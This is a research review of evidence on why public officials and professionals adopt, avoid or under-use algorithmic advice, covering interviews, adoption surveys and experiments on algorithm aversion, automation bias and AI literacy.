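Many of the reasons participants gave Yu and Talwalkar would remain even if officials could judge tools perfectly. One public-sector researcher said that colleagues can explain a person's mistake, for instance by saying that someone failed to do their due diligence, but that an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain. A lawyer said that judges might avoid AI because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" if they later ran for office. A participant from medicine argued that a doctor who is liable for a patient wouldn't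 want an algorithm's instructions unless it took over the liability too. In the decision model, such worries increase the share of the loss that the official bears personally.

The same lawyer objected that the defence cannot cross-examine a risk score. Courts used to hear from probation officers and other experts about whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, and the defence could cross-examine them. Better accuracy figures would not fully answer this objection, because it concerns the defendant's right to challenge the evidence.

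Participants also defended their professional judgement. Several said that the best clinicians fit their decisions to the patient, and one said that caseworkers know things about the communities they serve that no model captures. This could be pride or a good reason to override a tool. For example, a caseworker might know that a claimant's employer has just gone bankrupt, which the fraud score may not take into account. Interviews cannot show how often such knowledge improves decisions.

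Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, found a similar mixture in UK local government. Between June and August 2025 they interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar bodies about AI in councils and in services for children with special educational needs. Participants said that staff had little formal training and that policies were too full of jargon for them to use. But they also described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing AI lack the authority or ability to act. The law requires support plans to fit the individual child, and one participant said parents' biggest fear was that all the plans would start to look the same. Councils had few suppliers to choose from and depended on them to act on complaints. Councils also struggled to justify spending public money on tools that saved staff hours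 rather than cash.

Lyu and colleagues also found that councils bought AI tools because they were anxious about falling behind, although error rates rarely came up in council discussions. Meanwhile, staff were secretly pasting sensitive case notes into public chatbots. Participants in special needs services blamed some of this on official caution, since employers that were slow to provide an approved tool left staff to find their own. An organisation can therefore decline to adopt AI while its employees use tools that nobody there has assessed. In one near miss, a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found, when she read the summary, that it was completely different from the original.

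This evidence suggests that being unable to assess tools is a problem in councils, but that it leads to careless adoption at least as readily as to refusal. But the sample was small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own networks and referrals.

### Faults in the tools and missing evidence

Sometimes officials avoid a tool because it is bad, or because nobody has shown that it is good. In *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 studies and consulted 21 experts to draw up an unranked list of 13 obstacles. The list includes officials' lack of knowledge and technical competence, with separate entries for poor data, outdated computing, opaque algorithms, cost, and doubts about whether AI-generated decisions are accurate and fair.

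Officials can be right to refuse a tool if its data are poor, even when the software is sound. If the benefits office's records of past fraud are incomplete, a score trained on them will reflect which claimants investigators happened to catch. An official who knows the records well might distrust the score for that reason without understanding how it works.

The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, a chapter of advice for governments, quotes a 2025 finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that there is "a surprising lack of evidence" on whether AI tools work. This is a problem for the explanation that officials avoid tools because they lack the skills to assess them. If a supplier has never tested its fraud score on real claims, a statistician reading the forty-page report can hardly judge the tool better than the head of the benefits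 office can, because good and bad tools would pass either person's check at similar rates. Training would help officials notice that the evidence is missing, which might lead them to refuse more tools.

The OECD also discusses caution unrelated to a tool's quality. Rules that legislators meant to be flexible become more rigid as they pass down a hierarchy, because each level interprets them defensively. The chapter cites a European Commission survey of 576 public managers in seven countries, which found that leaders could encourage adoption by offering incentives and money, but that managers were generally dissatisfied with what they were getting.

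### How many officials use AI

Surveys of use do not show that officials avoid AI in general. In an early one, *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) analysed answers from 690 US local officials in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The officials rated their support for several uses of AI on a five-point scale, and the study scored their experience with AI from 0 to 3. Each extra point of experience went with 0.235 points more support for self-driving vehicles and 0.165 points more for autonomous surgery. The most experienced officials therefore supported self-driving vehicles by about 0.7 points more than the least experienced. Officials who worried more about biased algorithms or privacy were less supportive.

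The experience score measured officials' use of AI, so this finding does not show that people who understand AI accept it. The score counted whether officials used AI at home or at work and whether they used services such as Netflix that recommend films or music. Using such services does not teach anyone to evaluate facial recognition, which the more experienced officials also favoured. People who like new technology may both use and approve of more of it. The survey also did not ask officials to distinguish good systems from bad ones, so greater support might have meant accepting both.

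Use has since grown quickly. In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis reports surveys by the polling company Gallup in which 43% of US public-sector employees said in late 2025 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 17% in mid-2023. The figure for private-sector employees was 41%, though more of them used AI frequently. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) gives a higher figure, from a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. These figures depend on what counts as use, and they combine the use of chatbots to tidy emails with the use of systems that affect someone's benefits.

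Makridis considers management an important influence on whether employees use AI. In US public bodies that had adopted AI, 65% of employees whose managers strongly supported it used it frequently, compared with 37% of those whose managers gave little support. Managers may well give more support where AI is already useful, so the gap doesn't show how much their support increases use. Makridis adds that many employees who have access to AI don't use it because they cannot see how it applies to their work. Such employees could avoid the tools without distrusting them or feeling unable to judge them.

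Organisations' own lists of AI systems are better evidence of adoption than employees' answers. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, draws on interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies and on the inventories that US agencies must publish, though the Defense Department is exempt. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times the 2023 total, though better reporting probably accounts for some of the growth. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still in trials or earlier stages.

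The technologists described hesitant leaders, slow procurement and budgets that officials have to plan well over a year ahead. Some leaders did not understand the technology or have time to learn about it, while others were interested but had no money to spare. The inventories also contain evidence that agencies use tools they have not fully assessed. More than 85% of the systems in use that agencies classed as high-impact lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks, though agencies may have carried out checks that they did not report.

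### What surveys mean by a skills gap

A lack of skills is often the most common barrier reported in surveys. In the UK National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), 70% of the government bodies that replied said a lack of skills was a barrier to adopting AI, and 37% had deployed AI. The survey went to 89 bodies, according to a trade news report, Government Transformation's *NAO*, so the answers describe organisations, not individual officials.

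These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that officials refuse tools because they cannot assess them, since "skills" covers many things. *Skills shortfall a barrier to AI adoption in government* (Webber, 2024) reports that many of the British bodies were struggling to attract and keep capable staff. An office may be unable to install a fraud-scoring tool because it has no engineers to connect the tool to the claims system, even if its head is certain that the tool works.

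The consultancy EY (2026) found that 44% of US federal agency leaders named the workforce skills gap as the top barrier to their modernisation goals, though modernisation covers much more than AI. Brookings found that just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government had advertised since 2016 explicitly mentioned AI. This shows that agencies seldom tried to hire AI specialists, but it is only indirect evidence of whether anyone there could tell a good tool from a bad one.

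| Source | Who answered, or what the researchers counted | What "skills" or "experience" meant |
|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office | UK government bodies | Capabilities in the organisation, including specialists it struggled to hire and keep |
| EY | US federal agency leaders | Workforce skills for modernisation in general |
| Brookings | US federal job advertisements | Posts that mention AI |
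| Lyu and colleagues | 17 people working in or around UK public services | Few digital specialists, and little training in using AI |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 690 US local officials | Using AI at home or work, and using streaming services |

None of these measures tested whether officials could judge a tool they were shown. The measures may still be related to assessment skill, since an office with a good data team can ask that team to read the supplier's report. But an office could hire ten people to build chatbots and still be unable to evaluate a fraud score.

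New Zealand's government has repeatedly asked about barriers to using artificial intelligence (AI). In the 2026 round of the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence*, 59 organisations reported 545 uses of AI. They still named staff skills, cost and security most often as barriers, but reports of the key barriers had fallen significantly for the first time. The agency said that harder problems remained, including public acceptance and the reliability of AI. The survey cannot show whether better-trained staff have become more aware of real faults or have learned to use AI without becoming any better at judging it.

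### Why officials' answers cannot rank the causes

Even a perfectly worded survey would have trouble showing which reason matters most, because counting how often people name a reason does not show how many would adopt the tool if that reason went away. Suppose 100 offices reject a fraud score, and any reason an office names is enough by itself to make it do so. Sixty name both a lack of skills and cost, ten name only a lack of skills, and thirty name only liability. A lack of skills is the most common reason, with 70 mentions, and liability is the least common, with 30. Yet training would allow only ten offices to adopt the score, because the other sixty still couldn't afford it, while settling who is liable would allow thirty to adopt it.

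Officials may also prefer to give some reasons for avoiding a tool over others. A department that reports a skills gap blames nobody and strengthens its case for more staff. One that reports fear of bad headlines looks timid, and a caseworker who says she dislikes being told what to do by a computer may look obstructive. Surveys therefore probably overstate lack of skill as a reason, compared with fear of blame and loss of autonomy, though nobody has measured by how much. An official might also be mistaken about her own reasons.

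A lack of skill in assessing tools is especially hard to report accurately. An official who cannot read a test report may say that the tool is unreliable, which a researcher will then record as a fault in the tool. Officials who overestimate their own judgement won't report a lack of skill, while a statistician who knows how much can go wrong may be the first to say that the office needs more expertise. In the tabletop exercise, the officials with more technical expertise were the ones who asked for more detail about the system.

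## Experiments on whether professionals use accurate advice from algorithms

Experiments avoid the problems of self-reports by recording what people do with advice. In the usual design, participants estimate something, see advice and then estimate again. Researchers can give everyone the same advice but tell some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. If one group's estimates move further towards the advice, the stated source is the likely reason.

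### Weight on advice

The standard measure is weight on advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a caseworker thinks her office overpaid a claimant by £400. A tool estimates the overpayment at £800, and she changes her estimate to £520. She has moved £120 of the £400 between her first estimate and the tool's, so her weight on advice is 30%. It would be 0% if she ignored the tool and 100% if she adopted its figure.

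The right weight depends on how accurate she and the tool are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weight is

(her typical error)² / [(her typical error)² + (the tool's typical error)²]

If she and the tool are equally accurate, this is 50%, and she should average the two figures. If her errors are typically twice as large as the tool's, it is 80%. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people usually move only 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice, and are less accurate as a result. Because people underuse even human advice, an experiment needs a comparison group that receives human advice to show that an algorithm makes any difference.

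### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known evidence of algorithm aversion measures whether people choose an algorithm, not how much weight they give its advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory predicted how well past business students had done, using the students' application data. Some began with 15 practice rounds in which they saw their own results, the model's or both, while others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts that was close enough to the actual result.

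The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors in ranking US states by number of airline passengers were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Those who saw both the model's results and human results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

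Participants' beliefs make this result more puzzling. In the largest study, with 1,036 people recruited online, those without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17, when the true figures were about 6 and 2. People who had seen the model's results and their own expected 16 and 9, so practice had made their beliefs more accurate. They still thought, correctly, that the model's average error was smaller than their own, but they were less willing to use it. Even among people who expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

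As in the soldier-spotting experiments, people can know which option is better and still pick the worse one. A trial may therefore not persuade an official to use a fraud score she cannot assess. It would show her the score's mistakes, and she might reject the score for them even if her caseworkers made more. Letting people slightly modify an algorithm's forecasts partly remedies this. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that it made people more willing to use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect.

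Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 paper who had not yet seen the model make mistakes either preferred it to the human forecaster or had no preference. The paper therefore doesn't show that people dislike algorithms in general, though later writers often cite it as evidence that they do.

### When the public prefers algorithms

In most of their experiments, Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one, they asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. People gave the estimate a weight of 45% if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The gap was similar for predicting song rankings (37% and 21%) and romantic attraction (38% and 26%). The researchers also described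 the attraction experiment to 119 academics, most of them specialists in judgement and decision making, who on average predicted aversion to the algorithm.

These participants preferred algorithms but still underused them. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one person picked at random from a group of 314, and the algorithm's advice was based on the whole group's estimates. Logg and colleagues put the ideal weights at 50% for the person's advice and 100% for the algorithm's. Participants gave them 24% and 34%, so they fell further short with the algorithm. Even if a survey correctly found that people were more willing to listen to algorithms than to colleagues, those people might still use algorithms too little.

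Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, had 1,500 people estimate the size of crowds in photographs. Participants gave more weight to advice from "an algorithm" than to the average guess of 5,000 people, and the difference grew when the crowds were harder to count. In one of the three experiments, half of the advice was double the true number. Bad advice lowered the weight people gave to the average guess by 11 percentage points and to the algorithm's advice by more than 14. Bogert and colleagues describe this as penalising algorithms more heavily for bad advice, but it also means that people separated good advice from bad slightly better when they thought it came from an algorithm.

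### National security professionals

The participants in those experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. For their fourth experiment, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees or contractors, through specialist email lists. They compared these professionals with 301 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probability of three events. The advice on the events was an average of forecasts from a large forecasting tournament. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the advice to either forecasters or an algorithm.

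They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors in the forecast probabilities that an event will and won't happen. The score ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

| Event | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | It delivered 76,230 | 0.08 |
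| A North American or EU country, or the EU, imposes sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Sanctions came on 29 December | 1.55 |
| The UK formally starts to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | It did so in March | 0.42 |

The public again gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30% typical in such studies. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the public's were more accurate when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm's advice.

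That loss is less certain than the difference in weight, because it depends on only three events, and different events could easily have changed its size or even turned it into a gain. The advice was badly wrong on the cyber question, although Logg and colleagues call it high quality. Anyone who copied it on all three events would have had an average Brier score of 0.68, worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% each time.

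### Lack of skill or too much confidence

The professionals discounted advice from both the algorithm and the human forecasters. If they had ignored the algorithm because they could not assess algorithms, they should have given more weight to the human forecasters. They were also at least as sure as the public that they knew what an algorithm was, rating themselves 5.4 out of 7 against the public's 5.0. Across both groups, people who were more sure of this took less advice from either source.

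People's confidence in their own judgement fits the results better. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to bet on an algorithm or on a human estimate before seeing how well either performed. When the human estimate was a stranger's, 88% chose the algorithm, but when it was their own, only 66% did. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm. When Dietvorst and colleagues made the bonus easier to earn, people became more confident in their own forecasts and bet on the model less often, although their confidence in the model hardly changed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that people who overestimate their own competence may rely on AI less than they should.

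Older research also links expertise with taking less advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a forecasting rule and did worse as a result. Logg and colleagues cite a different study in which experienced lawyers gave less weight to advice about verdicts than law students did.

Logg and colleagues did not measure how confident the professionals were in their own forecasts. They expected the professionals to feel more expert about sanctions than about Tesla or a stranger's weight. But their main analysis combined all four tasks, so it cannot show whether the professionals resisted advice most on their own subject. The two groups also differed in age, sex and the prizes on offer. The 70 professionals were nearly all men, and many did not make forecasts often.

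The first weight-guessing experiment provides slight evidence that skill matters. People who were better with numbers gave more weight to the algorithm's advice, but not to advice from other people. The correlation was only 0.21, however, and Bogert and colleagues found no tendency for people who counted crowds more accurately to favour the algorithm. Being good with numbers or at counting crowds is also not the same as being able to judge a tool.

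The professionals also had little basis for judging the advice. They knew that it came from "an algorithm" and concerned a forecasting tournament, but they had no record of its past accuracy. Irlenbusch defines under-reliance as rejecting useful AI "despite credible evidence of performance". Many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants under-relied by that definition because they had watched the model outperform them, but the professionals had seen no such evidence. An employer would generally want an analyst to find out where a figure came from before changing a forecast.

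### Dutch civil servants and a score with stated accuracy

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, did tell participants how accurate the advice was. Participants imagined sitting on a Dutch school board that had three teachers on a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. They were told that the score had proved 95% accurate. Some were also told that it came from a machine-learning algorithm, and others that it came from consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to rely on the score or the evaluation.

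The participants in the first two studies were members of the public, who can sit on Dutch school boards. Those in the third were civil servants from national and local government, including the police and defence. The third study took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials using an algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud.

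| Participants | Dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when it came from an algorithm | Did so when it came from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Only the difference among the civil servants was statistically significant. It looks like algorithm aversion, since the score and its stated accuracy were the same under both labels. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute it mainly to the scandal, which a third of the civil servants mentioned when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% followed the consultants', a difference that could be due to chance. If the scandal was the cause, the officials who became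 warier did so because they knew more about how algorithms had failed, not because they were unable to judge one.

The difference between the two labels is also small compared with the share of civil servants who overrode the score, which was more than nine in ten under either label. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on what "95% accurate" means. Suppose the score correctly identifies the weakest of three teachers 95% of the time, and the written evaluation's errors are independent of the score's. A board member should then overrule the score only if the evaluation is right more than 95% of the time, which seems unlikely for a paragraph written by human resources. By that standard, nearly all the civil servants relied on the score too little.

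Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had designed the task to detect the opposite mistake, automation bias, which means relying too much on an algorithm. They based it on the case of Sarah Wysocki, a US teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation at work. They therefore treat overriding the score as reassuring. Since the teachers in the task were imaginary, there was no later performance to show whether overriding the score was a mistake. Participants may also have doubted that anyone can predict teachers' performance with 95% accuracy, and the researchers gave them no evidence for the figure. The written evaluation explained why someone had criticised a teacher, whereas the score came without reasons.

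How often people followed the score also depended on the teacher's name. In the second study, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The source of the score did not significantly affect this gap. Among the civil servants the pattern was reversed, with 5.0% dismissing the teacher when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again attributed this to the scandal. Neither group had reason to think the score was more accurate for one teacher than for the other.

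### Police officers and advice that matches their own judgement

Professionals might use advice mainly when it agrees with their own judgment. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested this with 124 Dutch police officers, who worked through up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, a mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two places to wait for them. The researchers knew from interviews which place officers would normally choose. For example, officers expect cash machine robbers to head for the motorway. The system recommended the officers' usual choice in some cases and the other place in the rest, sometimes with a short explanation.

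Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Recommendations that matched professional judgement averaged about 5.3. Those that did not match averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Matching had a statistically significant effect on trust, but explaining did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues call this confirmation bias and write that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought. But average trust was above the middle of the scale even for unexpected recommendations. Some difference in trust is also reasonable. Suppose an officer working alone picks the right place 70% of the time, the system does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time, and when they disagree, the system is right 63% of the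 time. An officer with perfectly calibrated trust would therefore trust the system less when it disagreed, but would still follow it.

These scenarios had no correct answer, so they cannot show whether officers relied too little on the system. Officers also knew nothing about its accuracy. They saw the recommendation before choosing a place, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that they relied on it.

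The weak effect of explanations matters for the claim about skill because explaining a tool is an obvious way to help people assess it. Selten and colleagues' sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. But in a later predictive policing experiment, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), explanations combining text and pictures made retired police officers trust the system more without improving their decisions. An explanation of one recommendation may be convincing even if it gives people little information about how often the system is right.

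### How common algorithm aversion is

Recent reviews no longer treat aversion as the normal response to algorithms. Irlenbusch, who surveyed experiments mainly from 2020 to 2026, concludes that people neither reject nor defer to algorithms across the board. They may underuse a good system because it is opaque, threatens their autonomy or belongs to an institution they distrust, and they may also over-rely on a poor one. Sunstein and Gaffe emphasize aversion more, but note that researchers have studied the preference for algorithms much less than aversion to them.

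There is little evidence that professionals specifically dislike algorithms. The national security professionals discounted advice from people as well as algorithms, and Selten and colleagues did not compare the AI system with a human adviser. Only the Dutch civil servants clearly treated an algorithm less favourably than people, and that was just after a scandal. There is stronger evidence that experienced people keep to their own judgement whoever is advising them.

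### What short tasks can show about choosing a tool

Someone choosing a fraud score has to work out how accurate it is, whereas researchers may simply tell participants that a score is 95% accurate. If participants believe the figure and still reject the score, they must have a reason other than being unable to assess it. Such experiments cannot show how many offices refuse tools because nobody there can understand the supplier's report. Leaving the accuracy out, as in the experiment with the national security professionals, does not solve this problem, because then even an expert has nothing to assess.

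Most of these experiments also study reliance rather than adoption, since someone else had already decided to supply the advice. Dietvorst and colleagues came closer to studying adoption by making people commit to one forecaster for a whole series of forecasts. But their participants risked a few dollars and had no supplier to negotiate with or staff to persuade. Irlenbusch advises treating laboratory results as evidence that a mechanism exists, and is cautious about expecting effects of the same size elsewhere.

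Workers may also refuse good advice to protect their reputations. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who forecast an outcome using an algorithm's signal and their own private information. In the model, less skilled workers would do best to follow the algorithm, but following it suggests that they have nothing to add, so they sometimes override it to look more able. A caseworker whose manager reviews her decisions may feel this pressure far more than an anonymous volunteer does. Because the skill these workers lack is in the job itself, teaching such a caseworker to evaluate fraud scores would not remove her reason to override one.

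Officials also use a tool for months or years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that repeated experience with systems that work well could make officials more deferential. Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that early mistakes could discourage officials from using a tool before that happens. One-off scenarios cannot show which effect is stronger. In addition, neither the Dutch studies nor the study of national security professionals gave participants both a good tool and a bad one, with evidence that a skilled reader could use to tell them apart.

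## Experiments on whether knowledge of AI makes trust more accurate

The national security professionals who gave little weight to an algorithm's advice were confident that they knew what an algorithm was, but nobody tested whether they did. Other researchers have measured what people know about AI and compared it with how they respond to AI advice. A few have also randomly assigned training, which gives better evidence of whether knowledge changes the response.

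"Knowledge of AI" could mean different things for the head of the benefits office. She could take a course on how AI works and learn that a fraud score repeats patterns in old claims, including the mistakes in them. She could look up the score's track record and find, say, that it caught 60% of the fraud in a neighbouring office last year. Or she could learn to test it by having investigators check a random sample of her own office's claims and comparing their findings with the scores.

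The course would teach her what to ask about any score, but not whether this one works. She could learn that from the track record if her claimants resemble the neighbour's, but the record would not help her judge the next tool. Knowing how to run a test would help her judge both this tool and the next. In the decision model, a course might change only her belief about how many tools are good (p), while a test improves her ability to tell good tools from bad ones (s and f). Most of the research measures the kind of knowledge a course provides.

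### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, conducted in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had only seven or ten seconds to look and some of the aircraft's features were unclear.

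In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going through it, and randomly chose whether the suggestion was right or wrong. In a ninth, control condition, respondents received no suggestion and could not change their answer.

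Horowitz and Kahn scored each respondent's AI background from 0 to 1. Experience, such as programming or using translation apps, made up two fifths of the score, and familiarity, such as following news about AI, made up another two fifths. The remaining fifth was for knowledge, measured with two quiz questions. Knowledge got less weight because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both questions correctly. The score therefore mostly measures contact with AI.

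They expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People with no background would distrust AI, people with some would trust it too much, and people with a lot would come closer to trusting it appropriately. Their statistical model estimated how often respondents changed their answer after advice from the AI:

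| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

The data support the rise in this curve better than the fall. Based on the model's published coefficients, switching peaks at an index score of about 0.42, but three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so for most people more background went with more switching. The predicted switching rate falls to 16% only at a perfect score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9, where the predicted rate is about 19%.

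Switching rates also do not measure accuracy, since a respondent who switches in a quarter of rounds might be correcting her mistakes or abandoning right answers. The rates are even harder to interpret because the AI was right only about half the time in a task with two possible answers. Its advice was no better than chance, although respondents could not have known that. The people who switched least were the wisest given how the AI performed, but they may have relied on it too little given the claim that it had been extensively tested.

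Horowitz and Kahn report one result about accuracy, for respondents who got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right. When these respondents switched answers, those with the least AI background moved to the right answer about 50% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This is the experiment's best evidence that background helps people tell good advice from bad. But the result leaves out everyone who kept a wrong answer after receiving correct advice, which is the mistake an official makes when she ignores a reliable tool.

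The descriptions of testing served as a crude track record, which some respondents used more than others. Those with above-average trust in AI switched more often when they read that the algorithm had been extensively tested, while the description made little difference to those with below-average trust. People with perfect practice scores also responded to the descriptions, switching about 20% of the time for the well-tested AI and 16% for the AI still in testing, while those who had done badly in practice switched at nearly the same rate for both. An agency's published test results may therefore have the least effect on the officials who distrust AI most.

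### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where every student learns something about AI and military technology. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, which now weighted experience, familiarity and knowledge equally, and the comparison group averaged 0.25. About 14% of the cadets answered both quiz questions correctly.

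In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4% and 45.1%). Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever made the cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

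That conclusion depends on what they counted. The numbers of rounds, 1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets, match the number of easier rounds in which each group received any AI advice, right or wrong. Nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right, so the rates should be about twice as high:

| Outcome | Group | Rounds | Share of all rounds with AI advice | Approximate share of rounds where it could happen |
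|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | Public | 143 | 9.0% | 18% |
| Followed wrong advice | Cadets | 20 | 3.9% | 8% |
| "Rejected" right advice | Public | 718 | 45.1% | 90% |
| "Rejected" right advice | Cadets | 229 | 44.4% | 89% |

The corrected figures for wrong advice agree with Kahn and colleagues' own regression, which covers only rounds with wrong advice and gives estimates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The figures for right advice cannot be rates of rejection. For the public to reject 90% of right advice, their first answers would have had to be wrong at least 90% of the time, yet they got 52% of the practice rounds right. The count must include people who kept a first answer that already agreed with the advice. For example, a cadet who said "enemy", saw that the AI agreed and kept that answer would count as averse to algorithms.

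This mistake could hide a real difference between the groups, because the cadets were better at the task and got 77% of the practice rounds right. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, correct advice would have contradicted the public in about 382 rounds and the cadets in about 59. The public switched in 78 of those rounds (20%) and the cadets in 29 (49%). On that estimate, the cadets were more than twice as likely to accept correct advice that contradicted them. The estimate is rough, since the practice rounds had no time limit. The paper also gives the public's overall switching rate as 23% in one place and about 12% in another. *Adjust for Trust*, a 2025 paper on AI assistance, avoids the mistake by counting only disagreements, as Guo and colleagues' reliance level does.

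The West Point study therefore does not show whether education cures under-reliance, although its published figures suggest that it does not. In the regression on wrong advice, people with more AI background made errors about as often as people with less, once the researchers controlled for whether they were cadets or members of the public. Something else about the cadets must explain most of the difference between the two groups. The cadets were students at a selective academy, nearly all from one country, who expected to use such systems in war. They also took part three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The public's practice scores were close to chance, so some of them may not have been trying.

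The cadets' results also fit the 2023 curve poorly. With the original weights, their average background score would be roughly 0.39, near the peak of that curve, so they should have switched more often than the public, but they switched less often.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to this part of the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It does show that the cadets cared about testing, which is what an official should want from a supplier. But the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other, and respondents saw no test results, so a supplier could earn the same confidence just by claiming that its tool was extensively tested.

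Skill at a job is also different from knowledge of AI, and older research linked it with taking less advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did about equally well on the questions the AI would have got right. With most kinds of AI suggestion, the tutors got those questions wrong more often than the public did, so they gained less from the help. The gap disappeared when the AI gave written reasons alone, but not when it also highlighted parts of the text.

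### People who know less may want AI more

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in several studies that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance made people avoid AI. They measured literacy mainly with quizzes of 17 or 25 questions, and receptivity by how much people used AI, wanted to use it or preferred it to a person for a given task. In one study, undergraduates who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it for their assignments. Across 27 countries, people were also more receptive to AI where literacy was lower.

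In four surveys, about two thirds or more of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

Tully and colleagues attribute the result to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a poem or judge a joke may feel awe when it does so, and awe makes people want to use it. Someone who knows that the program is matching patterns feels less awe. Fear and doubt cannot explain why the more literate participants were less keen to use AI, because they thought it more capable and more ethical and were less afraid of it.

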